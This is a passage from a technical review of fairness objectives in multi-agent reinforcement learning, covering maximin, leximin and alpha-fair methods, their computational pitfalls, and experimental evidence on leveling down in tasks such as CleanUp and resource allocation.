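The general reason is Jensen's inequality, which Zhang and Shah (2015) use in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty* to prove that the expected minimum never exceeds the minimum of expectations. The error can reverse the ranking of two policies. If a second policy always gives both agents 4.6, a designer who tests each policy for one episode will on average score the second one higher, at 4.6 against 4.5.

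The algorithm also uses the same episodes to pick the agent with the lowest return and to compute the update, so it tends to pick an agent that was unlucky in those episodes. Ju and colleagues call their update unbiased, but they define this in a footnote as approaching the true value as the batch becomes infinitely large. Using a separate batch for the update would remove the effect of reusing the data, but the algorithm could still pick the wrong agent.

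### The early repair: regularized maximin

In 2014, Zhang and Shah proposed adding a small multiple of the average return to the minimum:

$$V(\pi) = \min_i J_i(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

The best policy under this objective is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off. To prove this, suppose $\pi^*$ maximizes $V$ and some $\pi$ leaves no agent worse off and at least one better off. The minimum under $\pi$ is then at least as high and the sum is strictly higher, so $V(\pi) > V(\pi^*)$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ maximizes $V$.

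Unlike leximin, this rule breaks ties in the lowest return by the average, so it ranks (2, 4, 20) above (2, 9, 10), and leximin does the reverse. Its ranking of policies also depends on $\varepsilon$. An extra delivery by robot 1 adds $1+\varepsilon/4$ to the objective and one by any other robot adds $\varepsilon/4$, so one delivery by robot 1 counts as much as $1+4/\varepsilon$ by the others. Policy A overtakes policy C when that number falls below 210, or when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.019. Zhang and Shah intended $\varepsilon$ to be arbitrarily small, but noted that a larger value could suit some applications.

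Adding the same term to the policy-gradient algorithm would let the other robots learn when robot 1 is stuck, but only slowly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each robot's return enters the update at 1/400 of its usual weight, while the noise from robot 1's return keeps its full weight. A value of $\varepsilon$ small enough to preserve maximin's priority may therefore be too small for learning from samples.

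Zhang and Shah avoided this difficulty because they computed policies from a known model of the environment. Their first method is a linear program. Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the group takes joint action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by a factor $\lambda$. Each agent's return is then a linear function of $f$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{f,\,z}\quad & z + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_i\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)\\
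\text{subject to}\quad & z \le \sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,R_i(s,a) \quad\text{for every agent } i,\\
& \sum_a f(s',a) = b(s') + \lambda\sum_{s,a} T(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s',\\
& f(s,a)\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The variable $z$ can't exceed any agent's return, so maximizing $z$ raises the lowest return. The second constraint requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there, $b(s')$, plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $f(s,a)/\sum_{a'}f(s,a')$.

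The program needs a constraint for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. The second method therefore treats the problem as a two-player game. The first player chooses a joint policy to maximize the payoff, and the second chooses an agent to minimize it. The payoff is the chosen agent's return plus the small multiple of the average. Both players can randomize, and the first player's best strategy is the mixture of policies that solves the original problem.

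The algorithm starts with a few policies and agents and adds others as needed. In the movie example, ignoring $\varepsilon$, it could start with player X and the policy "both see the movie", which gives X 2. Y gets only 1 under that policy, so the algorithm adds Y. The best policy for Y is the ballet, so it adds that too. The solution of the enlarged game is to choose each policy half the time, which gives each player 1.5 on average. Adding other policies or agents wouldn't change this, so the algorithm stops. It mixes the two extremes, whereas the policy-gradient algorithm switches between them.

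Zhang and Shah tested both methods on a simulated factory in which each work cell is an agent and neighboring cells can pass resources to each other. They used an approximation in the game method to handle larger factories.

| Cells | Resources | Time, linear program | Time, game | Lowest return, linear program | Lowest return, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 68 seconds | 11 seconds | 157.67 | 154.24 |
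| 4 | 20 | 22 minutes | 35 seconds | 250.59 | 239.87 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 minutes | 49 seconds | 104.33 | 97.48 |
| 5 | 20 | no result | 5 minutes | no result | 189.62 |
| 6 | 18 | no result | 43 minutes | no result | 153.63 |

The game method lost less than 8 percent of the lowest return wherever both methods produced a result. In the factory with four cells and 20 resources, the fair policy gave every cell a return of about 251. The cells would get between 180 and 235 if they never shared, and the policy with the highest sum left two of them worse off than if they hadn't shared. Because the fair policy's four returns are equal and Pareto-efficient, plain maximin would have led to the same returns. The experiment therefore supports maximin over maximizing the sum in this factory, but it doesn't test the added term.

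Mixing policies also requires coordination. If X and Y each toss their own coin instead of sharing one, they go to different places half the time. Each then has an expected return of 0.75, which is less than either would get if they always went to the movie together. Zhang and Shah acknowledge that separate policies derived from a randomized joint policy may not be optimal.

### What has replaced it

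Newer methods learn without a model, and several keep the idea of an opponent who picks out the worst-off agent. Park and colleagues use the fact that

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi) = \min_{w}\max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weighted sum and shifting weight toward agents that are doing badly. In the maze, it collected 0.96 of the one item of type 1 and 2.88 of the three of type 2, far more than the method trained on the minimum.

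The right weights alone don't determine the right policy. In an example from Park and colleagues, the learner repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With equal weights, the first two options are equally good, but always choosing one of them leaves the other return at zero. Choosing each of them half the time raises the lowest return the most. Park and colleagues add a small bonus for acting randomly, which brings the learner close to that policy.

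A stuck agent would still cause a problem. Any weight on a robot that can make 10 deliveries raises the best weighted sum above 2, so all the weight moves to robot 1, leaving almost nothing to optimize except the bonus for randomness. Giving every agent a minimum weight, as the regularized objective does, prevents this, and so does a generalized Gini function with positive weights. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi list that function among current training objectives, but they also allow weights of zero, which would bring the problem back.

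Other recent methods set minimum rewards instead of directly maximizing the lowest one. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), a learner plays against a regulator that enforces a minimum reward for each group. In one test, the learner quickly raised every group's average reward to the required 0.04. As the requirement rose, total reward fell, until all groups received the same. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) penalizes rewards below the amount promised to each agent, but not rewards above it.

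*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each update can leave the agent's policy unchanged, so with exact calculations no round lowers the objective. With a finite alpha, every agent's return keeps a positive weight, so the others can keep learning when the agent with the lowest return is stuck.

### Computing leximin in stages

When an agent's return can't be raised any further, leximin holds that return fixed and moves on to the next-lowest. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) analyzes a standard procedure for this, with one stage per agent. The first stage finds the highest possible lowest return. The second maximizes the second-lowest return without letting the lowest fall, and so on. If only A and B are available, the first stage finds a lowest return of 2 and the second selects A.

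The procedure finds the leximin optimum if every stage is exact, but learning produces only estimates, so each stage needs a tolerance. Suppose noise makes robot 1's best return look like 2.01 when it is really 2. If the second stage requires at least 2.01, no policy qualifies, and an algorithm that keeps trying to meet the requirement will work on robot 1 forever, again blocking improvements for the rest of the group.

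Too large a tolerance weakens the priority leximin gives the worst-off agent. If C is available, the first stage gives 2.1. A tolerance of 0.1 then lets robot 1's return drop to 2, and the second stage selects A. In effect, the tolerance sets a floor of 2 for robot 1. Estimating returns precisely enough to distinguish 2 from 2.1 takes many episodes. If robot 1's deliveries have a standard deviation of 1 per episode, the difference is twice its standard error only after about 800 episodes of each policy.

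Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) show in *Leximin Approximation* that a common variant may never end if its solver is slightly inaccurate. The variant raises all returns together, fixes those that can't go any higher and continues with the rest. Suppose two agents share one unit, so both can get 0.5, but the solver finds only 0.49 for each. Either agent could still reach 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the procedure fixes neither. In the warehouse, a slight underestimate of robot 1's best return would have the same effect.

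Hartman and colleagues analyze another algorithm that always ends. If its solver gets at least 90 percent of the optimum at each stage, the result is within about 11 percent of leximin, however many agents there are. This guarantee uses their own definition of approximate leximin and doesn't ensure that every agent's return is close to its value under exact leximin.

A small error can change those returns a lot. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using a predictor's error rates for three groups of people. If we convert the error rates to accuracies and choose a specific value for the example's small gap, one predictor gives the groups (0.5, 0.5, 1) and another gives (0.498, 1, 0.5). Leximin selects the first. But if the first stage allows an error of 0.001, the procedure can use each predictor half the time, which gives (0.499, 0.75, 0.75)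 and lowers the third group's accuracy from 1 to 0.75. Keeping that loss below 0.01 requires a tolerance below 0.00004, and measuring an accuracy of 0.5 with a standard error that small takes over 150 million test cases.

Diana and colleagues respond by defining approximate leximin so that it takes earlier errors into account, and give algorithms that achieve it. The algorithms constrain sums of the highest error rates instead of the error rate at each rank, which makes the problem easier to optimize.

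Abernethy and colleagues prove that a small enough tolerance always works if the achievable profiles are all the mixtures of finitely many profiles. This guarantee covers a group that has finitely many states and actions and can mix its policies, but not a neural network that can represent only some policies. In one of their examples, where the set of achievable profiles has a curved boundary, the highest return can be 0.75 instead of 1 no matter how small the tolerance is.

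Minimizing the single formula $\sum_i e^{-c\,u_i}$ with a large $c$ also approximates leximin. With four agents and $c=10$, the two lowest returns are at most about 0.14 below their leximin values. The third-lowest can stay far below its leximin value even when $c$ is very large.

### Scoring agents against their own best

Another way to stop a stuck agent from blocking the group is to score each agent by its shortfall, the difference between its own highest achievable return and its actual return. The group then minimizes the largest shortfall. A stuck agent always has a shortfall of zero, so the algorithm never selects it while another agent could do better.

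Agents that can be helped only by making others much worse off also lose most of their influence over the group's policy. Robot 1 falls short by 0.1 under policy A, while the other robots each fall short by 7 under policy C. If the group can mix the two policies, it uses C in only about 1.4 percent of episodes.

However, an agent that can't achieve much loses priority. Suppose the group can either raise robot 1 from 1.1 deliveries to its maximum of 2.1 or raise a fast robot from 8.9 to its maximum of 10. The group helps the fast robot because its shortfall is 1.1 and robot 1's is 1, even though the fast robot already makes about eight times as many deliveries.

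*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) shows a similar effect when a single model predicts income from age. In survey data from North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as for white workers'. Minimizing the largest shortfall captured 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but made predictions for white workers worse than guessing the average.

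Han and colleagues propose scoring each group by the share of its possible improvement that it gets:

$$\rho_i = \frac{u_i - d_i}{u_i^{\max} - d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is its result under some baseline and $u_i^{\max}$ is its best possible result. Maximizing the lowest share gave both groups 57 percent. If the baseline itself is available, this rule never leaves a group below it.

But depending on the baseline, this score can again make the other robots lose many deliveries for a small gain to robot 1. With a baseline of zero for every robot, the score is each robot's return as a share of its own maximum, as in the price-of-fairness bounds, and the group again uses policy C in about 6 percent of episodes. If the baseline is policy D, with one delivery each, the group uses C in about 10 percent. If the baseline is policy B, with two each, robot 1 can improve by only a tenth of a delivery, and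 that tenth counts as its entire possible improvement. The group then uses C in about 53 percent of episodes, and the other robots fall to about 6.3 deliveries each.

If an agent's baseline is its only possible return, its share is zero divided by zero. Han and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every group can improve. Their bound on the learning error grows in inverse proportion to the smallest possible improvement, so learning becomes unreliable when an agent can barely improve. They also define a leximin version of their rule, but leave open how to compute it efficiently.

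Both scores require the designer to know each agent's best possible return, which may take a separate training run for every agent. If the run for robot 1 goes badly, the designer will underestimate what robot 1 could achieve, and the group will have less reason to help it.

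## What have groups trained on fairness objectives actually done?

In most of these experiments, a fairness objective raised the returns of the worst-off agents, while the group's total fell moderately or rose. In a few cases nobody gained, either because learning failed or because the objective penalized inequality directly. None of the experiments was designed to test an agent that can't be helped, or one that can be helped only at a large loss to the others, so there is little evidence about the cases where maximin does worst.

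When a group switches from one training objective to another, the main possibilities are:

- The worst-off gain and others lose.
- Everyone gains.
- Everyone loses.
- Only the better-off lose and nobody gains, which is leveling down.

Telling these apart requires every agent's return, which papers seldom report. Many give only the total and the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when all returns are equal and close to 1 when one agent in a large group has everything. If the total rises, some agent must have gained, so leveling down is impossible. If the total and the index both fall, these figures can't rule it out. Even a higher total with a lower index doesn't prove that the worst-off gained. Going from (2, 2, 10, 10) to (1, 9, 9, 9) raises the total from 24 to 28 and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.21, but halves the lowest return.

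### Apples and a polluted river

In the simulated task CleanUp, agents earn rewards only by harvesting apples. Apples stop growing when the river gets too polluted, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning the river. Xu, Braud and colleagues trained seven agents on this task in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), once to maximize the sum of their returns and once to maximize the sum of the logarithms of their returns, which is Nash welfare.

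The group trained on the sum collected about 40 apples per episode. Only two agents harvested, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. The group trained on logarithms collected about 120 apples, or roughly 17 per agent, and all seven got similar amounts.

The total tripled, but at least one agent probably did not gain. The two harvesters had about 40 apples between them, so at least one averaged 20 or more, above 17. The five agents that had harvested nothing gained far more than the harvesters could have lost.

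The result is also weaker evidence against the sum than it seems, because the group trained to maximize the sum did not maximize it. That group collected fewer than 120 apples, although a policy exists that collects at least 120.

Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent trained on the sum gets credit for apples that others pick, whatever it does itself, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions help. The logarithmic objective divides each agent's part of the learning signal by that agent's expected return, which they say greatly reduces the influence of the others' rewards.

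Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They varied how much weight each agent gave to the others' logarithms relative to its own. Groups with a weight of 0.7 collected the most apples, and those with full weight collected the fewest. Groups with a weight of 0.2 also collected fewer than those with 0.7, because agents had less reason to clean the river. So some of the improvement may come from a clearer signal about each agent's own actions, which could also help a group trained on the sum.

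Logarithms can also make cooperation easier to sustain among partly selfish agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $T$ the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Suppose each player maximizes the logarithm of its own payoff plus $a$ times the logarithm of the other's. Xu and colleagues show that neither player then gains by abandoning mutual cooperation if

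$$a \;\ge\; \frac{\ln T - \ln R}{\ln R - \ln S}.$$

With payoffs of $T = 6$, $R = 4$ and $S = 1$, the threshold is 0.29. If the players used payoffs instead of their logarithms, it would be $(T-R)/(R-S)$, or 0.67. Defecting pushes the other player's payoff close to zero, where the logarithm falls steeply, so a small concern for that player is enough to deter defection.

In a later paper, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, the same four researchers gave groups trained on the sum a better chance of doing well. They used newer algorithms for both the sum and alpha-fairness, and made the episodes five times as long. In CleanUp, the alpha-fair groups' advantage in total apples was now minimal. In Common Harvest, where apples regrow only if enough are left, the alpha-fair groups collected slightly more apples than the groups trained on the sum and shared them more equally.

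Where the total rose slightly, there was no leveling down. But the paper doesn't report the lowest return, so we can't tell whether the worst-off gained. Hughes and colleagues had found in 2018 that penalties for inequality could help a group collect more on the same two kinds of task.

Agents in both tasks can also zap one another, which moves the target to a random place. Zapping would be an easy way to level down, because an agent can make another worse off without gaining any apples. In Common Harvest, zapping fell almost to zero in the groups trained with an alpha of 1 or 1.5. With one of the two algorithms, it remained more common in the groups trained on the sum or with an alpha of 0.5. In CleanUp, groups still zapped 50 to 100 times per episode under every objective.

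Alpha values above 1 caused a different problem. Performance deteriorated because the objective came to depend heavily on the agents that were learning worst. The researchers add 0.1 to every return before applying the formula. At an alpha of 0.5, an agent with a return of 0 then has 14 times the weight of an agent with a return of 20. The ratio rises to 201 at an alpha of 1 and about 2,850 at 1.5. If the agent at 0 stops improving, the others still have some weight, but too little for stable learning. For one of the algorithms at an alpha of 1.5, the researchers had to limit policy changes in CleanUp to a tenth of the usual size.

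### When the fair action also pays more

Some experiments can't distinguish maximin from maximizing the sum of returns because both favor the same behavior. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi trained a mediator to raise the lowest return by choosing which agent leads at each stage of a game. The agents pursued only their own rewards. The table gives the leader's reward first and the follower's second.

| Two-player game | Selfish leader | Fair leader |
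|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 and −2 | 2 and 1 |
| Chicken | 7 and 2 | 6 and 6 |
| Collecting resources | 5 and 1 | 4 and 4 |

In every game the fair action has the higher total as well as the higher minimum, so a mediator trained on the sum would also encourage it. Training on the minimum makes a difference only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperating leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. The agents there have to take turns as leader to get equal payoffs, which doesn't lower the group's total.

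The mediator made an agent less likely to lead again if it had earned more than its share, so agents could keep the advantage of leading only by acting fairly. In chicken, this incentive alone wasn't enough in the last of the four steps, when there was no later turn to lose. One agent learned to act fairly three times and selfishly once, which would give it 25 and the other agent 20. When the mediator could also threaten to transfer rewards at the end, the agent acted fairly throughout and both could get 24.

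Whether everyone gained from the mediator depends on the comparison. In the game of chicken, the mediator gives both agents a return of 24. With a fixed leader who always acts selfishly, the leader gets 28 and the other agent gets 8, so the leader loses 4 under the mediator. With two selfish leaders who take turns, each gets 18, so both gain 6 under the mediator. In the experiments, the mediator reached the highest possible minimum return in chicken, with two agents and with four, and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi compared the mediator with fixed leaders, alternating leaders and voting, but not with a mediator that maximized the sum of returns.

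### Gains that others paid for

In other experiments, the worst-off gained and the better-off paid for it. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, trained groups of four to ten agents to share limited resources. Each agent scores the actions open to it, and a central program picks the combination with the highest total score that the available resources allow. The training objective is

$$(1-\beta)\,\bigl(\text{total return}\bigr) \;-\; \beta\,\bigl(\text{variance of the returns}\bigr).$$

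They tried three methods. The joint method learns a single score for total return and fairness together. The split method learns a separate score for each, so users can change $\beta$ after training. The fairness-only method adds a learned fairness score to an existing estimate of total return.

In one task, ten agents grow bigger and faster with each resource they collect, so early winners tend to keep winning. With the joint method and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the lowest return was 3.6 and the total was 140. With the split method and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the lowest return was 8.9 and the total was 108. The lowest return rose by 5.2, while the other nine fell by 37 in total, about seven times as much. Some of those nine may also have risen, since the variance fell from 27 to 1.3.

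Sharing reduced the group's total return much less in a task where four agents compete for one job that rewards whoever holds it. An agent has to leave the job before another can take it, so each handover wastes time. In this task, Kumar and Yeoh tested the Fair-Efficient Network, a 2019 method by Jiang and Lu in which a high-level network controls when each agent acts greedily and when it acts fairly. With this method, one agent held the job almost all the time, the total return was 99.9, and the lowest return was 0. With the fairness-only method, the total was 96 and the lowest return was 22.7. Three agents gained more than 22 each, the fourth lost about 75, and the group's total fell by 4 percent.

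This doesn't show that Jiang and Lu's method fails in general, because they designed it for agents that take resources first-come, first-served, and Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt it to a central program. Kumar and Yeoh's tables also don't include a group trained only on the total, so they compare fairness methods only with each other.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) compared several objectives on a simpler problem. A group of two to ten agents repeatedly picks one of several options. Each option has an average reward between 0 and 1 for each agent, which can differ between agents. A policy sets the probability of picking each option. The researchers computed the best policy for every objective in 7,776 artificial cases, using the true average rewards, so learning errors did not affect the results.

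| Objective | Share of the highest possible total | Equality score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Nash welfare | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Generalized Gini function | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Maximin | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Least inequality | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Maximin reduced the total by only 4 percent on average, so drastic losses like those in the warehouse example are evidently not typical of these randomly generated cases. But a few cases could still have had very large losses, and the paper doesn't report lowest returns.

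Maximin reduced the total reward more in a test with real preferences. Caiata and colleagues sampled 50 people from a dataset of rankings of four options, and gave each person 0.9 for their first choice, 0.63 for their second, 0.37 for their third and 0.1 for their last. These rewards add up to 2, so picking an option at random gives everyone an expected reward of 0.5. Maximin, the Gini function and least inequality all produced perfect equality and 80 percent of the highest total, which is consistent with picking at random.

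The sum is highest when the group always picks the same option, which 19 of the 50 people ranked first. The published scores imply that a few people ranked it last. Switching to the random policy would raise those few from 0.1 to 0.5 and lower the 19 from 0.9 to 0.5. Maximizing Nash welfare kept 99 percent of the highest total and had an equality score of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for maximizing the sum. The equality scores alone therefore show little about what people gain and lose.

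In Zhang and Shah's factory, one of the few cases where every agent's return is reported, the two worst-off cells gained and the other two lost.

### When nobody gains

In a harder version of the job task, four agents also have to move around a grid to reach the job. In one result, no agent earned anything. The Gini and alpha-fair rows are for SOTO, a 2021 method by Zimmer and colleagues that can train agents on either objective. The last column is one tenth of the total minus nine tenths of the variance, the formula Kumar and Yeoh used to choose $\beta$ for each of their own methods.

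| Method | Lowest return | Total | Variance | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 17.0 | 88.4 | 25.1 | −13.8 |
| Split | 18.1 | 88.6 | 13.4 | −3.2 |
| Fairness-only | 13.1 | 61.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 0 | 94.9 | 1,683 | −1,506 |
| SOTO, Gini | 4.9 | 80.6 | 242 | −210 |
| SOTO, alpha-fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alpha-fair agents were perfectly equal because none of them ever did the task. With the Fair-Efficient Network, one agent earned almost all of the total of 94.9. Compared with that result, the alpha-fair outcome fits the pattern of leveling down, because the best-off agent loses everything and no one gains. Ranking the methods by variance alone would put the alpha-fair agents first.

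The idle group has the lowest alpha-fair score of the six, so its agents were idle because they failed to learn what the objective rewards. The paper doesn't explain why they failed. Logarithms are steep near zero, which may have made the learning signal erratic before any agent had earned anything.

The formula in the last column, however, does rank the idle group above the joint and split methods, even though every agent earned a substantial return under both. Kumar and Yeoh used the formula only to compare versions of the same method, but anyone who used it to compare all six would prefer an outcome in which all four agents have nothing to one in which the worst-off agent has 18.1.

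The formula also ranks the fairness-only method above the split method. The fairness-only method has lower variance, but its returns are also lower at every rank, from the worst-off agent to the best-off. Its four returns average 15.4 with a variance of 4.6, so the highest can be at most 19.1 and the second-highest at most 17.6. With the split method, the lowest return is 18.1 and the highest is at least the average of 22.2.

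With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the training objective itself scores the fairness-only result lower than the split method's, at about 48 compared with 68. Kumar and Yeoh suspect that the fairness-only method falls behind because its fixed estimate of the total becomes unreliable when fairness changes what the agents do. But a designer who trains with a safe objective can still end up with a leveled-down policy if they use a different objective to choose the final model.

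Suppose four agents have equal returns and one of them could earn 1 more. The total would rise by 1 and the variance by about 0.19. Under the formula, the higher total adds 0.1 to the score and the higher variance subtracts 0.17, so the score is better if the agent leaves the reward uncollected. Because variance grows with the square of the returns, making every reward ten times as large would multiply the total by ten and the variance by a hundred. A weight that avoids leveling down at one scale can therefore cause it at another.

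Least inequality, the last objective in Caiata and colleagues' comparison, can level down even when learning succeeds. Suppose the most equal policy gives every agent the same return $e$. That policy is also available under maximin, so the maximin policy gives every agent at least $e$. Switching from it to the most equal policy therefore cannot raise any agent's return and may lower some.

In the artificial cases, that switch reduced the average share of the highest total from 96 to 86 percent. The switch can't help the worst-off in any of these cases, since no policy has a higher lowest return than maximin. Where exact equality was possible, nobody gained, though the averages don't show how often it was possible. Among the 50 people who ranked four options, the two objectives gave the same scores, so there is no sign of waste there.

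Training on the minimum can also leave everyone worse off when the algorithm gets stuck, as it did in Park and colleagues' maze. So there are at least two ways for nobody to gain, and a designer can't tell which has occurred from an inequality index alone.

### The agents these experiments leave out

None of these experiments isolates a worst-off agent that the group can't help, or can help only at a large loss to the group. Kumar and Yeoh's remaining task comes closest to the second case. Five agents compete for one resource at each step, and the central program assigns values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to giving it to the first through fifth agents. Always choosing the fifth agent gives the highest total, an average of 1 per step, while equal shares average 0.6, which is 40 percent less.

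But the fairness measure in this task counts the resources each agent receives, and every agent can receive them equally well. Moving a resource from the fifth agent to the first is a one-for-one transfer by that measure. Even with the program's values, the loss is only five times the gain, compared with 210 times in the warehouse example.

Some of Caiata and colleagues' artificial cases contain a stuck agent, apparently by accident. The agent likes every option equally, so its return doesn't depend on the policy. Such an agent is usually well off because the researchers set the reward for its favorite options to the highest of several random numbers. When it is the worst-off, some of maximin's average loss of 4 percent may be waste from ties, but the paper doesn't separate these cases from the rest.

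The same paper's proof that fairness goals can conflict contains a good starting point for a proper test. One option gives agent 1 a reward of $M$, between 0 and 1, and gives the others nothing. A second option gives 1 to every agent except agent 1. Any other options give nothing to anyone.

Suppose there are ten agents. Agent 1 is stuck if $M$ is 0 and costly if $M$ is 0.01. The table shows what each objective would recommend based on expected returns. Agent 1's return is listed first, and the return of each of the other nine is listed second.

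| Objective | $M = 0$ | $M = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Maximin | all policies tie | 0.0099 and 0.0099 |
| Leximin | 0 and 1 | 0.0099 and 0.0099 |
| Nash welfare | all policies tie | 0.001 and 0.9 |
| Gini, each weight half the one before | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Least inequality | 0 and 0 | equal, anywhere from 0 to 0.0099 |

When $M$ is 0.01, maximin picks agent 1's option 99 percent of the time. The other nine lose 8.9 in total for agent 1 to gain 0.0099, a ratio of 900 to one. Nash welfare picks agent 1's option 10 percent of the time for any $M$ above 0, however small. Under the Gini function, agent 1 gets nothing in either case.

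Researchers could train the same learning algorithm on each objective, with the same number of episodes and the same tuning effort. They should test a range of values of $M$, including 0, and report all ten returns from every run. Since the right answer for each objective is known in advance, they could tell whether a bad result came from the objective or from a failure to learn.

They should also train the other nine agents without agent 1, to measure directly how much worse, if at all, those nine do when a stuck agent is present. The same comparison would work in a simulated warehouse where researchers can set one robot's speed and how much the others have to slow down to help it.
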